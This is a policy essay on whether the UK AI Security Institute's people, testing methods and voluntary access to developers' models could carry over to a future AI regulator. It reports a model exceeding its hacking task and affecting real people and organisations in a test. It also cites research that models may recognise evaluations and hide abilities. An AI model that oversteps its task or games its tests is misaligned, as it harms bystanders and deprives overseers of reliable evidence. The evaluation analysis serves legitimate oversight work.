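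Staff can also resign, whatever the transfer scheme provides. AISI attracts researchers partly by offering them freedom to pursue their own research ideas and opportunities to publish. A regulator's testers would often work on cases that someone else had chosen, to a legal timetable, and might have to keep their findings confidential during an investigation. Some would welcome the chance to have their results acted on, but others would go back to research.

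### Researchers, lawyers and investigators

The institute has mostly hired people to find out what models can do. Advertisements that WiredGov carried in early 2024 sought research scientists, research engineers, software engineers and a head of information security. The 15 senior appointments of 2025 followed the same pattern, with no lawyer, economist or investigator among them. Regulators need these other professions as well. Going by the posts the institute has advertised and filled, it could contribute roughly the following:

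| Regulator's work | Who does it | What the UK institute could contribute |
|---|---|---|
| Test models and check developers' safety claims | Research scientists and engineers | Most of its technical team |
| Inspect a developer's offices and computer systems | Inspectors | Security engineers who know where to look but have not used legal powers |
| Establish who knew what before an incident | Investigators | Very little |
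| Draft orders and defend them on appeal | Lawyers | Very little |
| Estimate the cost of a rule and advise on fines | Economists | Some policy staff |
| Keep each case to its legal timetable | Case managers | Programme managers, after some training |

The missing professions are easier to find at short notice. The same list of senior appointments includes 12 lawyers lent to the CMA by law firms for five to eight months each. The Civil Service Commission's *October 2025 Exceptions at and above Pay Band 2* (2025) includes two investigative lawyers whom the Serious Fraud Office borrowed for about a year. These lists leave out permanent staff, so they do not show the full mix of skills at any of the three bodies. Still, Britain clearly has many lawyers who understand enforcement, and firms willing to lend them, but far fewer people who can judge whether a model would help someone make a pathogen.

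This supports Premise 2 fairly well. If a government can build only part of a regulator in advance, it makes sense to start with the skills that are hardest to find. But people with those skills would soon have two jobs. Cavanaugh and Camilleri already warn against overstretching the technical staff, and enforcement would take up more of their time, because the engineers who ran a test would also have to explain it to lawyers and defend it on appeal.

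### How much time a ready team saves

Four recent laws give a rough idea of how long a regulator takes to begin enforcing. In each case a team was already at work when parliament passed the law.

| Regulator and law | Team before the law | Law passed | First effect | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ofcom, Online Safety Act (UK) | Established regulator, preparing since 2020 | October 2023 | First safety duties enforceable, March 2025 | 17 months |
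| CMA, digital markets law (UK) | Specialist unit without the new powers, since April 2021 | May 2024 | First company designated for special rules, October 2025 | 17 months |
| Building Safety Regulator (UK) | Team inside the health and safety regulator | April 2022 | New approval system opened, October 2023 | 17 months |
| eSafety Commissioner, Online Safety Act (Australia) | Regulator since 2015 | July 2021 | Wider powers in force, January 2022 | 6 months |

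Much of the delay was procedural. Ofcom had to consult on its codes and lay them before Parliament, and the CMA has up to nine months to decide whether to designate a company. More engineers would have done little to speed up either process. A regulator with a prepared team can still start badly. After it opened, the Building Safety Regulator missed its 12-week target for approving new towers by months, partly because it had too few people to assess the applications.

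If a government starts hiring on the day it decides to regulate, it can build a technical team while parliament debates the bill. A team that already exists then saves time only if building one would take longer than the legal work:

time saved = time to build the team − time to pass the law and set up its procedures

If expertise can't be handed over, building it early saves no time. The UK institute published its first test results in May 2024, 13 months after the taskforce began, and needed about three years to pass 100 technical staff. The digital markets bill took 13 months to get through Parliament and the online safety bill took 19. Each regulator then needed another 17 months, which brings the totals to 30 and 36 months. If hiring began when a bill was introduced and took three years, having a team ready beforehand would save six months at most, and possibly nothing.

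The saving is larger if the government is slow to hire or quick to legislate. If it recruits nobody until the law has passed, an existing team could save up to 19 months. In an emergency, Parliament can pass an act within days, as it did for the coronavirus in March 2020. If ministers then had the regulator's procedures working within three months, an existing team would save between 10 and 33 months, depending on how large a team the regulator needed.

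These figures are rough, since the institute's growth depended on its budget as well as on how hard it was to find people. In a crisis, a government might spend more freely, but other governments might also be bidding for the same specialists. Still, the technical team is worth most to a state that legislates late and in a hurry. For a state that legislates at its usual pace, the benefit from staff alone looks closer to the rise from 20 to 25 in the worked example than to the rise from 20 to 45.

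### When people leave before the law arrives

All of these savings depend on keeping the team, and 2026 was a bad year for continuity in the UK institute's leadership. In mid-2026, AISI listed Adam Beaumont as interim director, Jade Leung as chief technology officer, Geoffrey Irving as chief scientist and Chris Summerfield as research director. Irving left the institute altogether, and the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) announced that Leung would give up her full-time role at the end of September because of personal circumstances but stay on as vice-chair.

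Irving's case shows that pay is not the only problem. *Why I joined AISI* explains that he took his first government job, after ten years in machine learning, partly because he thought coordination was important and under-resourced. In 2026 he and several colleagues from the institute's alignment team, which studied how to make AI systems reliably do what people intend, helped found Resolution, a nonprofit based mainly in Berkeley, California. They wanted to do theoretical research on a larger scale, and they stayed out of the AI companies partly so that they could speak more freely if they found only obstacles. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* promises salaries well above nonprofit and academic norms, but nothing to match the shares that leading AI companies offer. A larger allowance from the institute might therefore not have kept them.

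For a regulator, losing alignment theorists matters less than losing the people who run the tests, because theorising about future systems is quite different from checking a model against a legal standard. But the institute's testers have many of the same reasons to leave. Some staff described their jobs to The Star as a government "tour of duty", which suggests they never planned to stay.

Defenders of the option-value argument can reply that the state needs to keep the team, but not necessarily its founding members. If a quarter of the staff left every year, only about 42 percent of the original members would remain after three years. The team could still be as good as before if managers replaced those who left and the newcomers learned from experienced colleagues. Some of the institute's training has also reached people outside it. GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI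 risks within the UK government* reports that training developed by Peter Wallich, a former adviser at the institute, and a colleague reached over 400 civil servants. Such training may help a future regulator's policy staff understand testers' findings, though a short course won't teach them to test models themselves.

The reply is weaker when experienced people leave together, since fewer remain to train new recruits. Resolution acknowledges that experienced alignment researchers are scarce, that it may worsen the shortage by competing with others for the same people, and that it does not plan to train those who still need substantial mentoring. Wallich told GovInsider that rigid promotion structures frustrate civil servants and that slow security vetting can keep foreign experts out of classified discussions. Clearance for secret material usually requires at least two years of recent UK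 residence, according to AISI, and the highest level usually requires ten. A replacement from abroad may therefore be able to test models immediately but have to wait years to see intelligence about who might misuse them.

Staff who leave early can still influence the law, because an engineer who spends a year advising on a bill puts some of their knowledge into the text, even if someone else enforces it. In October 2026 Narayan said that the institute would publish its first view of where technical standards needed progress, and such standards could later help shape binding rules. But the engineers can pass on only what developers have let them see. According to The Star, the institute's researchers do not receive information about how companies train their leading models. They are therefore better placed to advise on which tests a law should require than on which training records a regulator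 should be able to demand.

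## Methods: from a research test to evidence that supports a legal order

An institute tests models to learn about them, but a regulator has to base orders on the results, and companies may challenge those orders in court. A method that works well for research can therefore fail as legal evidence, so the number of models an institute has tested is a poor guide to how much of its work a regulator could use.

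### How an evaluation works

An evaluation begins with a question about harm, such as whether a model could break into a company's computers without expert help. Staff turn the question into tasks whose outcome they can check. For hacking, these run from short puzzles called capture-the-flag challenges to cyber ranges, which are simulated networks the model must attack from start to finish. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) explained that the institute moved from adapting public puzzles to building its own ranges because the puzzles were too simple and unrealistic, and represented defensive monitoring poorly.

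Staff then choose a version of the model, decide whether to leave its safeguards on, and give it tools such as a command line. They also limit how long it can work by setting a budget of tokens, the small chunks of text that a model reads and writes. These choices can change the test result. The AI Security Institute's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes its work with Irregular, a security company that tests AI models. The two organisations found that evaluators need large token budgets to see what recent models can do.

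The model attempts each task several times, because it may succeed on one run and fail on the next. Staff score the attempts, read the records to check that the model did what the score implies, and compare its results with those of earlier models or human experts.

Inspect, an open-source framework that the institute published in May 2024, automates much of this routine. In the AI Security Institute's *Inspect* documentation, an evaluation has three parts. A dataset holds the questions and the correct answers or grading instructions. Solvers put the questions to the model and may prompt it to reason step by step or criticise its own answer. A scorer marks the result. In one example, Hannah and Noah are on a patio, where there is a sweater in a bucket. Noah leaves, and Hannah moves the sweater to the pantry. The model being tested has to work out where Hannah will look for the sweater, and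 a model also marks the answer.

Inspect can also run model-written code in an isolated environment, let people attempt the same tasks for comparison, and log every run. The AI Security Institute says it comes with over 200 ready-made evaluations. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that several other national institutes and independent evaluators use it, including some in the United States.

### Four conditions for inheriting a method

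None of this makes a result strong enough to justify an order. A regulator could rely on an inherited method only if it met four conditions:

1. Other competent testers can reproduce the result.
2. The result maps to a threshold in law, so that it helps decide whether a duty or power applies.
3. The method withstands challenge by the company, in court if necessary.
4. The method stays valid as models change.

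How strictly these apply depends on the order. A regulator needs much less evidence to see a company's records than to take a product off the market.

### The attack on Zero Energy

On 1 December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*. The paper reports that the two OpenAI models compromised the institute's hardest cyber range in every completed run, without human help.

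Zero Energy simulates the computer network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. According to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026), the institute spent five months designing, building and securing the network with the security firm SpecterOps, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cyber-defence agency, reviewed the design. The institute had planted a weak route for models to find in earlier ranges, but it planted none in this one, to see whether a model could discover one by itself.

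| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. Both Astra models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which the institute had not seen models do in its ranges before.

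The test had important limits. The institute switched off the models' cyber safeguards, and the network had automated security controls but no security team watching and responding. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that the range was smaller than most corporate networks and had no cloud systems or real users. A setup error gave the models more initial access to internal systems than the institute intended, though they had no login credentials. The institute called the result "a floor, not a ceiling" because the models may be capable of more than this range required.

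### Could someone else get the same result?

Luck is unlikely to explain the model's twelve successes in twelve runs on this network. If every run had the same chance of success, that result would imply, with 95 percent confidence, a chance of at least 78 percent. But more runs on the same network cannot show how well the model would do on a different one. A regulator would want results from at least one more range, and a rerun of Zero Energy without the setup error. In the next version, the institute plans to test two starting points separately, one outside the network and one with a foothold inside it.

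An outside expert would also need the same model, which only OpenAI can supply. The institute tested a pre-release version from 10 to 13 November, and OpenAI told the Guardian that it then launched the model with tighter safeguards. To repeat the test after a dispute began, a regulator would need legal power to make the company keep the version tested and provide access to it.

The international network of AI safety institutes has practised running tests together. In its first joint exercise, in 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 on general knowledge, several languages and whether it invented facts that were not in a text it had been given. Two larger exercises followed in 2025. One tested safeguards in ten languages, and its participants concluded that people still needed to check the models that marked the answers. The other tested AI agents for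 fraud, hacking and leaks of sensitive information. Australia took part in both 2025 exercises before it had an institute.

These exercises were meant to improve methods rather than to judge models, and they exposed differences in how countries set up and scored the same test. Because Llama is an open-weight model, which anyone can download, each institute could be sure of testing the same thing. That is much harder with a closed model like GPT-6.2 Astra. An agreed procedure would still help a regulator, because a company would find it harder to dismiss a method that several governments had already tried.

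### Which line did the models cross?

The institute said its results supported OpenAI's rating of both Astra models as "Critical" for cyber risk. Under OpenAI's criteria, a model reaches that level if it meets either of two conditions. The first is that it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, real-world critical systems without human help. The second, to which Zero Energy is relevant, is that it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target, from start to finish, when given only a general goal.

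This threshold is OpenAI's own, and the company can change it. British law has no equivalent, so even a perfect test would not show that OpenAI had broken a rule. Parliament would have to decide what a legal threshold measures. The Zero Energy result would be directly relevant if the threshold covered what a model can do without safeguards. But if it covered the danger from the product customers use, the institute would have tested the wrong thing, because customers get the model with its safeguards on.

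OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in its tests of jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick a model into giving forbidden help. If each attempt had an independent 8.5 percent chance of success, someone who tried ten times would get through at least once about 59 percent of the time. But real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI's monitoring might catch the user first. An attack on a network would also take many hours of help, much more than a single answer. A regulator therefore can't determine how dangerous the released model is from either OpenAI's figure or the institute's result, and would need to test the whole system with the safeguards on.

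A numerical threshold can separate models with nearly equal scores. ProPakistani's *GPT 5.5 Reportedly Ahead of Anthropic’s Hyped Up Mythos in Cybersecurity Test* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 passed 71.4 percent of the institute's hardest capture-the-flag tasks, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview 68.6 percent. The institute considered the gap to be within the margin of error, but a law with a 70 percent threshold would have applied only to GPT-5.5.

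### What the company's lawyers would argue

OpenAI could draw its objections from published sources. The institute has itself published the setup error and the lack of defenders. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* quotes the NCSC's warning that the results were not "proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation today". OpenAI could also cite Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, which describes tests that Irregular carried out with OpenAI on real systems. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, up from 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but left 140 unsolved.

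A regulator would have good answers to some of this. It does not have to prove that a model can break into every company. The NCSC also thought it possible, perhaps likely, that the latest models could compromise some British business networks, especially those that fall short of recommended standards. How closely a court would examine the science depends on the statute. Under the digital markets law that the CMA enforces, companies can appeal against penalties on their merits, but the tribunal reviews most other decisions only for unlawfulness, unfair procedure or irrationality. An AI regulator with the same arrangement could defend a reasonable technical judgement more easily than a fine.

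Secrecy would be harder to manage. If the institute published the full design of Zero Energy, developers could train models on it and the test would lose its value. But a company can't properly dispute a test it hasn't seen. British courts sometimes protect commercial secrets with a confidentiality ring, which lets only named lawyers and experts see the evidence. A regulator could use the same arrangement for a cyber range, although it would probably have to retire the range afterwards.

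The result would support some orders much better than others:

| Order | Support from Zero Energy | What the regulator would still need |
|---|---|---|
| Hand over test records and safeguard plans | Probably sufficient | A power to demand them |
| Protect the model's weights from theft | Strong, because a thief could try to remove the safeguards | Evidence about the company's current security |
| Offer advanced hacking help only to vetted users | Partial | A legal threshold, and tests of the released model with safeguards on |
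| Withdraw the model | Weak | Tests against active defenders, and reasons why a milder order would not be enough |

OpenAI already reserves its more permissive version for approved security users, according to Thesis9. An order would mainly stop the company from dropping that restriction later.

A legislature could also lower the standard of proof for temporary measures. Under the General Product Safety Regulations 2005, British authorities with reasonable grounds to suspect a breach could suspend sales for as long as they needed to organise checks. With a similar power over AI models, a regulator could have used the Zero Energy result to pause a release while it ran the missing tests. But it would have needed that power before the result arrived, which is a reason not to leave the whole law until later.

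### How quickly tests go out of date

Individual tests lose their value too quickly to satisfy premise 4, which requires them to stay useful until the state needs them. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish The Last Ones, the institute's 32-step simulated attack on a small, weakly defended network. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, and a newer version succeeded in 6, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. The institute then built Zero Energy and expected it to last much longer, but models solved it the first time the institute used it. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* suggests that capture-the-flag challenges, which are simpler, may also be close to saturation, the point where models score so highly that their scores no longer distinguish them.

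The digital markets and online safety laws took 30 to 36 months to reach enforcement. In that time, the institute could build six or seven ranges one after another, at five months each. A test named in a bill would therefore probably be obsolete before the bill took effect.

Saturation matters less for a legal threshold than for a research programme, though. Researchers want to know which model is stronger, but both Astra models solved Zero Energy every time, so only their speed and cost still separate them. A regulator may only want to know whether a model has crossed a threshold, and a test that every new model passes can still show that. It becomes inadequate when the threshold no longer matches the danger. Zero Energy might show that ten models need extra safeguards without showing which of them could also defeat a competent security team.

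Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test, for example by hiding an ability or following rules they would break elsewhere. Needham and colleagues found in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025) that leading models could already distinguish tests from real use much better than chance, though not as well as people. Such behaviour would cast little doubt on the Zero Energy result, because a model cannot fake a successful break-in, but it makes a test that finds nothing much less reliable. The Decoder also notes that, even without deception, the ranges cannot show whether a model failed because it lacked hacking skill or because it could not sustain a long plan. A regulator can therefore rely on an inherited test more safely to show that a model is dangerous than to show that it is safe.

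### What lasts longer

Inspect has remained useful through several generations of models since 2024 because it runs whatever tasks its users write. But it is open source, so a new regulator could download it without inheriting anything from the British institute, and so could a country that had never founded an institute. Inspect makes regulation easier everywhere but adds little to the case for keeping the British institute in particular.

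The skill of building tests is harder to copy. A team that has built several ranges knows how models cheat, how networks break during a run and how much computing a fair attempt needs, and can apply this to a harder range. But the team loses that skill when the staff who have it leave.

Past test results may become more useful with age, because nobody can go back and test a model at the time of its release. AISI found that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, performed about as well on 70 of its narrower cyber tasks as the best closed models released four months earlier. The Decoder reported that open models trailed by about seven months on The Last Ones. A regulator can use estimates like these to judge how long an order would be useful, since restricting one company's model achieves less once anyone can download a similar one. The NCSC expects open models to become about as capable as the Astra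 models during 2027.

But the records need careful handling. On The Last Ones, AISI averaged 10 runs for some models with budgets of up to 100 million tokens, but only 5 for others, and it capped the oldest models at 10 million tokens. Such differences could explain part of the apparent progress between two models. A regulator would need the original logs and settings as well as the published scores, and permission to use any material that developers had shared in confidence.

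### Making the company run the test

The European Union regulates AI in a way that depends less on any single government test. Its AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to evaluate them using standardised, up-to-date methods, including attempts to make the models misbehave. The law presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. In July 2025 independent experts completed a code of practice on how to comply. Signing the code is voluntary, but the Act's duties apply whether or not a company signs.

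Under the code's chapter on safety and security, a developer sets risk levels in advance, says which it would accept, tests the model before release and reports the results to the European Commission's AI Office, which enforces these rules. Cyberattacks are one of four risks that every signatory must assess. The developer must normally also bring in independent evaluators, unless it can show that the model is as safe as one already assessed or that it could not find qualified evaluators. The Commission can fine a company that breaks its duties under the Act up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

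The regulator can therefore act against a company for testing badly, without first showing through its own test that the model is dangerous. Tests can also improve without a new law, because companies must use current methods rather than a named range. The main weakness is that companies draft their own risk levels, so the AI Office needs people who can recognise a threshold set too high or a test run with too few tokens. The UK institute's staff could do that work even after every range they had built had become too easy for the models.

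A British law on the same lines would still leave the regulator with hard judgements. OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra as Critical when it released the model, so the regulator and the company would probably have agreed about what the model could do. They would have argued about whether its safeguards were good enough, which a test with the safeguards switched off could not have settled.

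## Relationships: does voluntary access survive politics and enforcement?

OpenAI gave the UK institute four days with GPT-6.2 Astra before release, although no British law required it to. Anyone can try a released model through an ordinary account, but the institute's most useful tests need an early copy, a version without safeguards, and company engineers who will answer questions. All of this depends on voluntary access, in which a developer agrees to let an institute test its models but may withdraw that agreement. According to the option-value argument, a regulator could inherit the relationships behind this access.

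### The record since 2023

In June 2023 Sunak announced that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic would give Britain early or priority access to their models for safety research. At Bletchley that November, a larger group of companies, including Meta and Microsoft, agreed to work with governments on testing models before and after release. They did not agree on a notice period, what testers should receive, or a penalty for refusing.

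Access was patchy at first. In April 2024 Politico reported that, of the four big developers, only Google DeepMind had given the institute anything like access before release. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, objected to companies having to jump through hoops in every jurisdiction. Access improved from that summer, though Time magazine reported in 2025 that Google had shared Gemini 2.5 Pro with the institute only after releasing it. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* reports that Narayan told Parliament on 8 July 2026 that the institute was receiving recent core frontier models before release from developers including Google DeepMind. Less than two months later, Anthropic launched a model without giving the institute access before release.

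| Date | Model | Access for the UK institute |
|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Before release |
| Late 2024 | An upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 | Before release, in joint tests with the American institute |
| March 2025 | Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | Reportedly only after release |
| Summer 2026 | Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 | A version without cyber safeguards |
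| 1 September 2026 | Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 | None before launch |
| 22 September 2026 | Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | Reportedly none before launch |
| November 2026 | OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra | Four days of testing before release |

The terms have been generous in some ways. In September 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI each said they had given the institute versions of their systems with weakened or missing safeguards, along with unpublished details of how the safeguards worked. OpenAI said the institute had sent it more than a dozen vulnerability reports. The companies were getting expert security work for free, which helps explain why access grew without a law. But four days is only enough time for tests that already exist, as Zero Energy did.

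### The American request of September 2026

The trouble began in June, when the United States temporarily restricted exports of Mythos 5 and Fable 5, another Anthropic model, which in effect barred foreign users from both. On 1 September Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1, with relaxed safeguards, for approved partners only. Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, reports that this was the first time the institute had missed the pre-release testing of an Anthropic model, although similar American organisations did get access. Anthropic said that only a set of American organisations could use the model for now, and that it was working with the US government to widen access.

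On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to let American agencies test new models first. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) recounts that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director and that a British official confirmed it the next day. A senior American official told Politico that the aim was to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners. The official also said "they're American companies" and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. If so, Washington had either applied the policy loosely or finished its earlier reviews in time for Britain to test before release.

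Two days before Politico's report, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. The request reportedly covered these models too (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). President Trump met the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, at the United Nations on the day of the launches.

The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the White House had reversed its decision. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters story, interpreted the change as a softer American stance on international AI safety efforts. Two days earlier, Trump's AI task force had said that developers must report security incidents. British ministers were meanwhile preparing to push for tougher security measures and international rules, according to *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026).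 None of these reports establishes whether British diplomacy, American politics or the completion of the American reviews restored access.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri count 17 days of disruption, which matches the gap between the Politico and Telegraph reports. The disruption lasted 40 days if measured from the launch of Mythos 5.1. Access was restored too late for a pre-release test of any of the four models that the companies had launched in September. The institute could still study Opus 5.5, Sol and Luna as an ordinary customer, but Mythos 5.1 was not on general sale.

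### An asset that a third party can withdraw

Anthropic appears to have stopped the institute's access because a government outside the arrangement asked it to, not because the two had fallen out. *Britain can't ban its way to AI power* (Dacombe, 2026) describes the institute's earlier access as patronage that depended on American companies and, officials suspected, on the American government. A regulator that inherited the institute's good relations with developers would therefore still need Washington's consent to keep its access.

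The timing is a problem for premise 4, that the assets keep their value until needed. American officials wanted the models first because they were worried about the security of their own systems. A model that is better at hacking will give them more reason to worry, and it is also the model a British regulator would most want to test. If access is less reliable for dangerous models than for harmless ones, it is worth less than its average record suggests.

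A British access law might have helped against an informal request from the White House, but not against an order. Because the White House only made a request, OpenAI and Anthropic could have replied that British law required them to hand over the models, and the two governments would then have had to negotiate. If Washington had instead imposed an export ban, as it did in June, the companies could not have obeyed both countries, and they would almost certainly have obeyed their own.

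### Would companies be as open with a regulator?

If Washington did not object, a new regulator could take over much of the practical side of the relationship, including secure connections to the companies' systems and, if the companies agreed, confidentiality agreements. Staff who moved would bring their contacts. The companies' beliefs about how officials will use the information they receive would be harder to transfer.

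An engineer who finds a way around a model's safeguards can tell the institute the same day. If the institute could impose fines, the company's lawyers would want to read the message first and might advise sending only what the law required. A regulator might then receive more documents than the institute does but learn less from each.

An accident in 2026 gives some idea of the value of openness. The institute gave Mythos 5 a hacking challenge in a simulated network and deliberately left internet access on, which was its standard practice at the time. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond its task and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute disclosed this in August, and in October it and Anthropic published parallel investigations. If the institute had been a regulator, it would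 have been investigating a company over a test that the institute itself had set up, and Anthropic would have had a legal reason to emphasise the institute's mistake.

Aviation regulators met the same problem in the 1970s. American pilots were reluctant to admit errors to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which could take away their licences. Since 1976 they have sent confidential reports to the space agency, NASA, instead. The FAA does not use these reports for enforcement, except after accidents or crimes, and it normally waives the penalty for an unintentional breach if the pilot reported it within ten days. This supports the view that people are more candid with a body that cannot punish them. But the FAA kept all its powers, so a protected channel was enough to make pilots candid even with a regulator in place.

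The absence of penalties does not guarantee candour either. A company has the strongest motive to keep quiet when the news is worst, and OpenAI was late in telling the Australian government about the breach of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme.

### Cooperation with sanctions in reserve

Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite set out the opposing case in *Responsive Regulation* (1992). They pictured enforcement as a pyramid. Most of the work happens at the base, where officials persuade companies to comply. If a company does not respond, officials send a warning, then seek a civil penalty, then prosecute, and at the top they suspend or revoke its licence. A company that starts to comply moves back down. Officials seldom need to escalate because both sides know that they can.

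The reasoning comes partly from game theory. A company and a regulator deal with each other many times, and each time the company may gain by evading the rules. It may exploit a regulator that always trusts it, but constant punishment makes it defensive and litigious. Ayres and Braithwaite favoured a strategy close to tit for tat, in which the regulator cooperates until the company cheats, then punishes it, and forgives it once it starts complying again. Sanctions also protect companies that cooperate willingly. Without them, a developer that delays a launch for testing could lose customers to a rival that skips the test.

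On this theory, the UK institute has the base of a pyramid with almost nothing above it. In *Safety first?* (2024), the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, was already calling for statutory powers to replace voluntary access. But a single drastic power would not be enough. Ayres and Braithwaite warned that an agency whose only sanction is extreme will find it politically impossible to use, and companies will know this. A power to ban a popular model from Britain would have that weakness if the institute had no milder sanctions. Powers to demand documents, impose daily fines and limit government contracts would be more believable.

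The evidence for responsive regulation is encouraging but comes from industries quite unlike AI. Braithwaite and Toni Makkai surveyed managers of 410 Australian nursing homes and found only weak support for the idea that fear of penalties drove compliance. They later found that homes did better at subsequent inspections when inspectors had treated their managers as trustworthy. Defenders of voluntary access could cite both results. However, the law allowed the government to cut off a home's funding, so the studies show only that trust helped where sanctions were available. Nursing homes are also less able than AI companies to move abroad or seek help from the White House.

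If Ayres and Braithwaite are right, a regulator has less need to inherit goodwill, because the law would secure basic access and officials could build trust on that. The regulator would lose, at least for a while, the information that companies now volunteer beyond any plausible legal duty. The years of voluntary work would still have some use, since officials who know what developers can easily provide are less likely to write demands needlessly expensive to meet.

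### The risk of capture

Regulatory capture occurs when officials come to serve the industry they oversee. Ayres and Braithwaite acknowledged that their approach makes this more likely, because the repeated friendly contact that produces cooperation also gives companies more chances to win officials over. An institute that depends on voluntary access is more vulnerable than most regulators, because a developer that dislikes a report can provide its next model late, or for two days instead of four. Staff may then soften their findings even if nobody asks them to.

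Careers also connect the government to the developers. Matt Clifford, who advised the prime minister on AI and helped organise the Bletchley summit, took a global lobbying role at Anthropic in 2026 while remaining chair of ARIA, a public agency that funds research. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee, called this a clear conflict of interest in a letter to Narayan, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), and asked what safeguards applied. The case illustrates how small a group the government and the developers both recruit from. It does not suggest that anyone altered a result, because Clifford did not run the institute's tests.

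The institute has published findings that developers are unlikely to have welcomed, including the Mythos 5 incident, and its director wrote openly to the prime minister about losing access. That counts against the idea that developers have already captured it. But outsiders can see only what it publishes. When it released its first results in May 2024, it did not name the five models, so outsiders could not check whether it had treated one company more gently than another.

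Ayres and Braithwaite proposed giving a third party, such as a public interest group, access to everything the regulator sees and the same right to take a company to court. For frontier AI, full access would be dangerous because a description of how to defeat a model's safeguards is useful to criminals. A vetted outside evaluator could fill part of this role. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, distinguishes government access from access by independent evaluators, whose purpose is assurance. If a regulator and an outside evaluator had both tested a model, the regulator would find it harder to hide a bad result.

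### Reynolds's case against compulsion

On 6 December 2026 the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, gave the government's main reason for not compelling developers. The most advanced models come from the United States and then, after a delay, from China, and he argued that no country could solve the problem with a law of its own. He told the BBC that a legal step would be counterproductive if Britain "lost access to the frontier models" as a result. *UK Rejects New Law to Slow Frontier AI* (Faisal, 2026) reports that he gave the same answer when asked about forcing companies to submit models for independent testing. *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away* (Corbett, 2026) reports that he also said removing the risks was "not as easy" as passing a law.

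The day before, Blaise Metreweli, head of the foreign intelligence service MI6, had described the risks of AI as potentially catastrophic and called on developers to allow independent testing of their most powerful models before release. She was appealing to companies rather than to Parliament, so she did not strictly contradict Reynolds, but they disagree about what to do if a company refuses. A refusal would leave a risk she considers potentially catastrophic unexamined, and Reynolds would accept that to keep the model available. MPs who want statutory access powers think he has struck the wrong balance.

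Reynolds's argument treats two kinds of access as one. The institute needs models before release to test them, while British businesses and public services need them after release to use them. He was mainly defending access after release, but declining to legislate did not secure either kind. Britain had no frontier AI law when foreign users lost Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in June 2026, or when the institute lost its early access in September.

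Reynolds's own government has also acted as though some compulsion were possible. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) reports that in October the government proposed a clause for the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would give it broad discretion to inspect AI companies and test their platforms, wherever the companies are based. In September, Narayan (2026) had written to Liam Byrne, chair of the business committee, that the full range of interventions remained under consideration. If Araujo and colleagues are right that fear of enforcement improves access, Reynolds weakened the institute's position when he told developers on television that mandatory testing would be counterproductive.

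### When would a developer leave?

A company facing a compulsory test could submit its model, defy the regulator or leave the British market. If it cares only about money, it submits when

cost of submitting < the smaller of (expected penalty, profit from Britain)

In an invented example, submitting costs the company £5 million in staff time and delay, the expected penalty for refusing is £30 million, and the company earns £200 million a year in Britain. It submits, and Reynolds's fear is groundless. But if the White House would punish it for submitting, at a cost of £1 billion, defying the British regulator becomes the cheapest choice. If Parliament then raised the expected penalty to £300 million, the company would leave Britain rather than submit.

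Reynolds is therefore right only when a company's home government objects strongly and British penalties are high. Ordinarily, a company loses little by complying with a legal requirement. The size of the penalty needs care, though, because a fine at the EU's 3 percent maximum would be £1.5 billion for a company with a worldwide turnover of £50 billion, which could be several times what it earns in Britain.

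### What developers have withheld from places that regulate

Developers have withheld or delayed AI products in Europe several times:

| Product | Where | How long | Law in dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Italy | About four weeks in 2023 | Data protection |
| Bard, Google's chatbot | European Union | About two months in 2023 | Data protection |
| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | European Union | About five months in 2024–25 | Competition |
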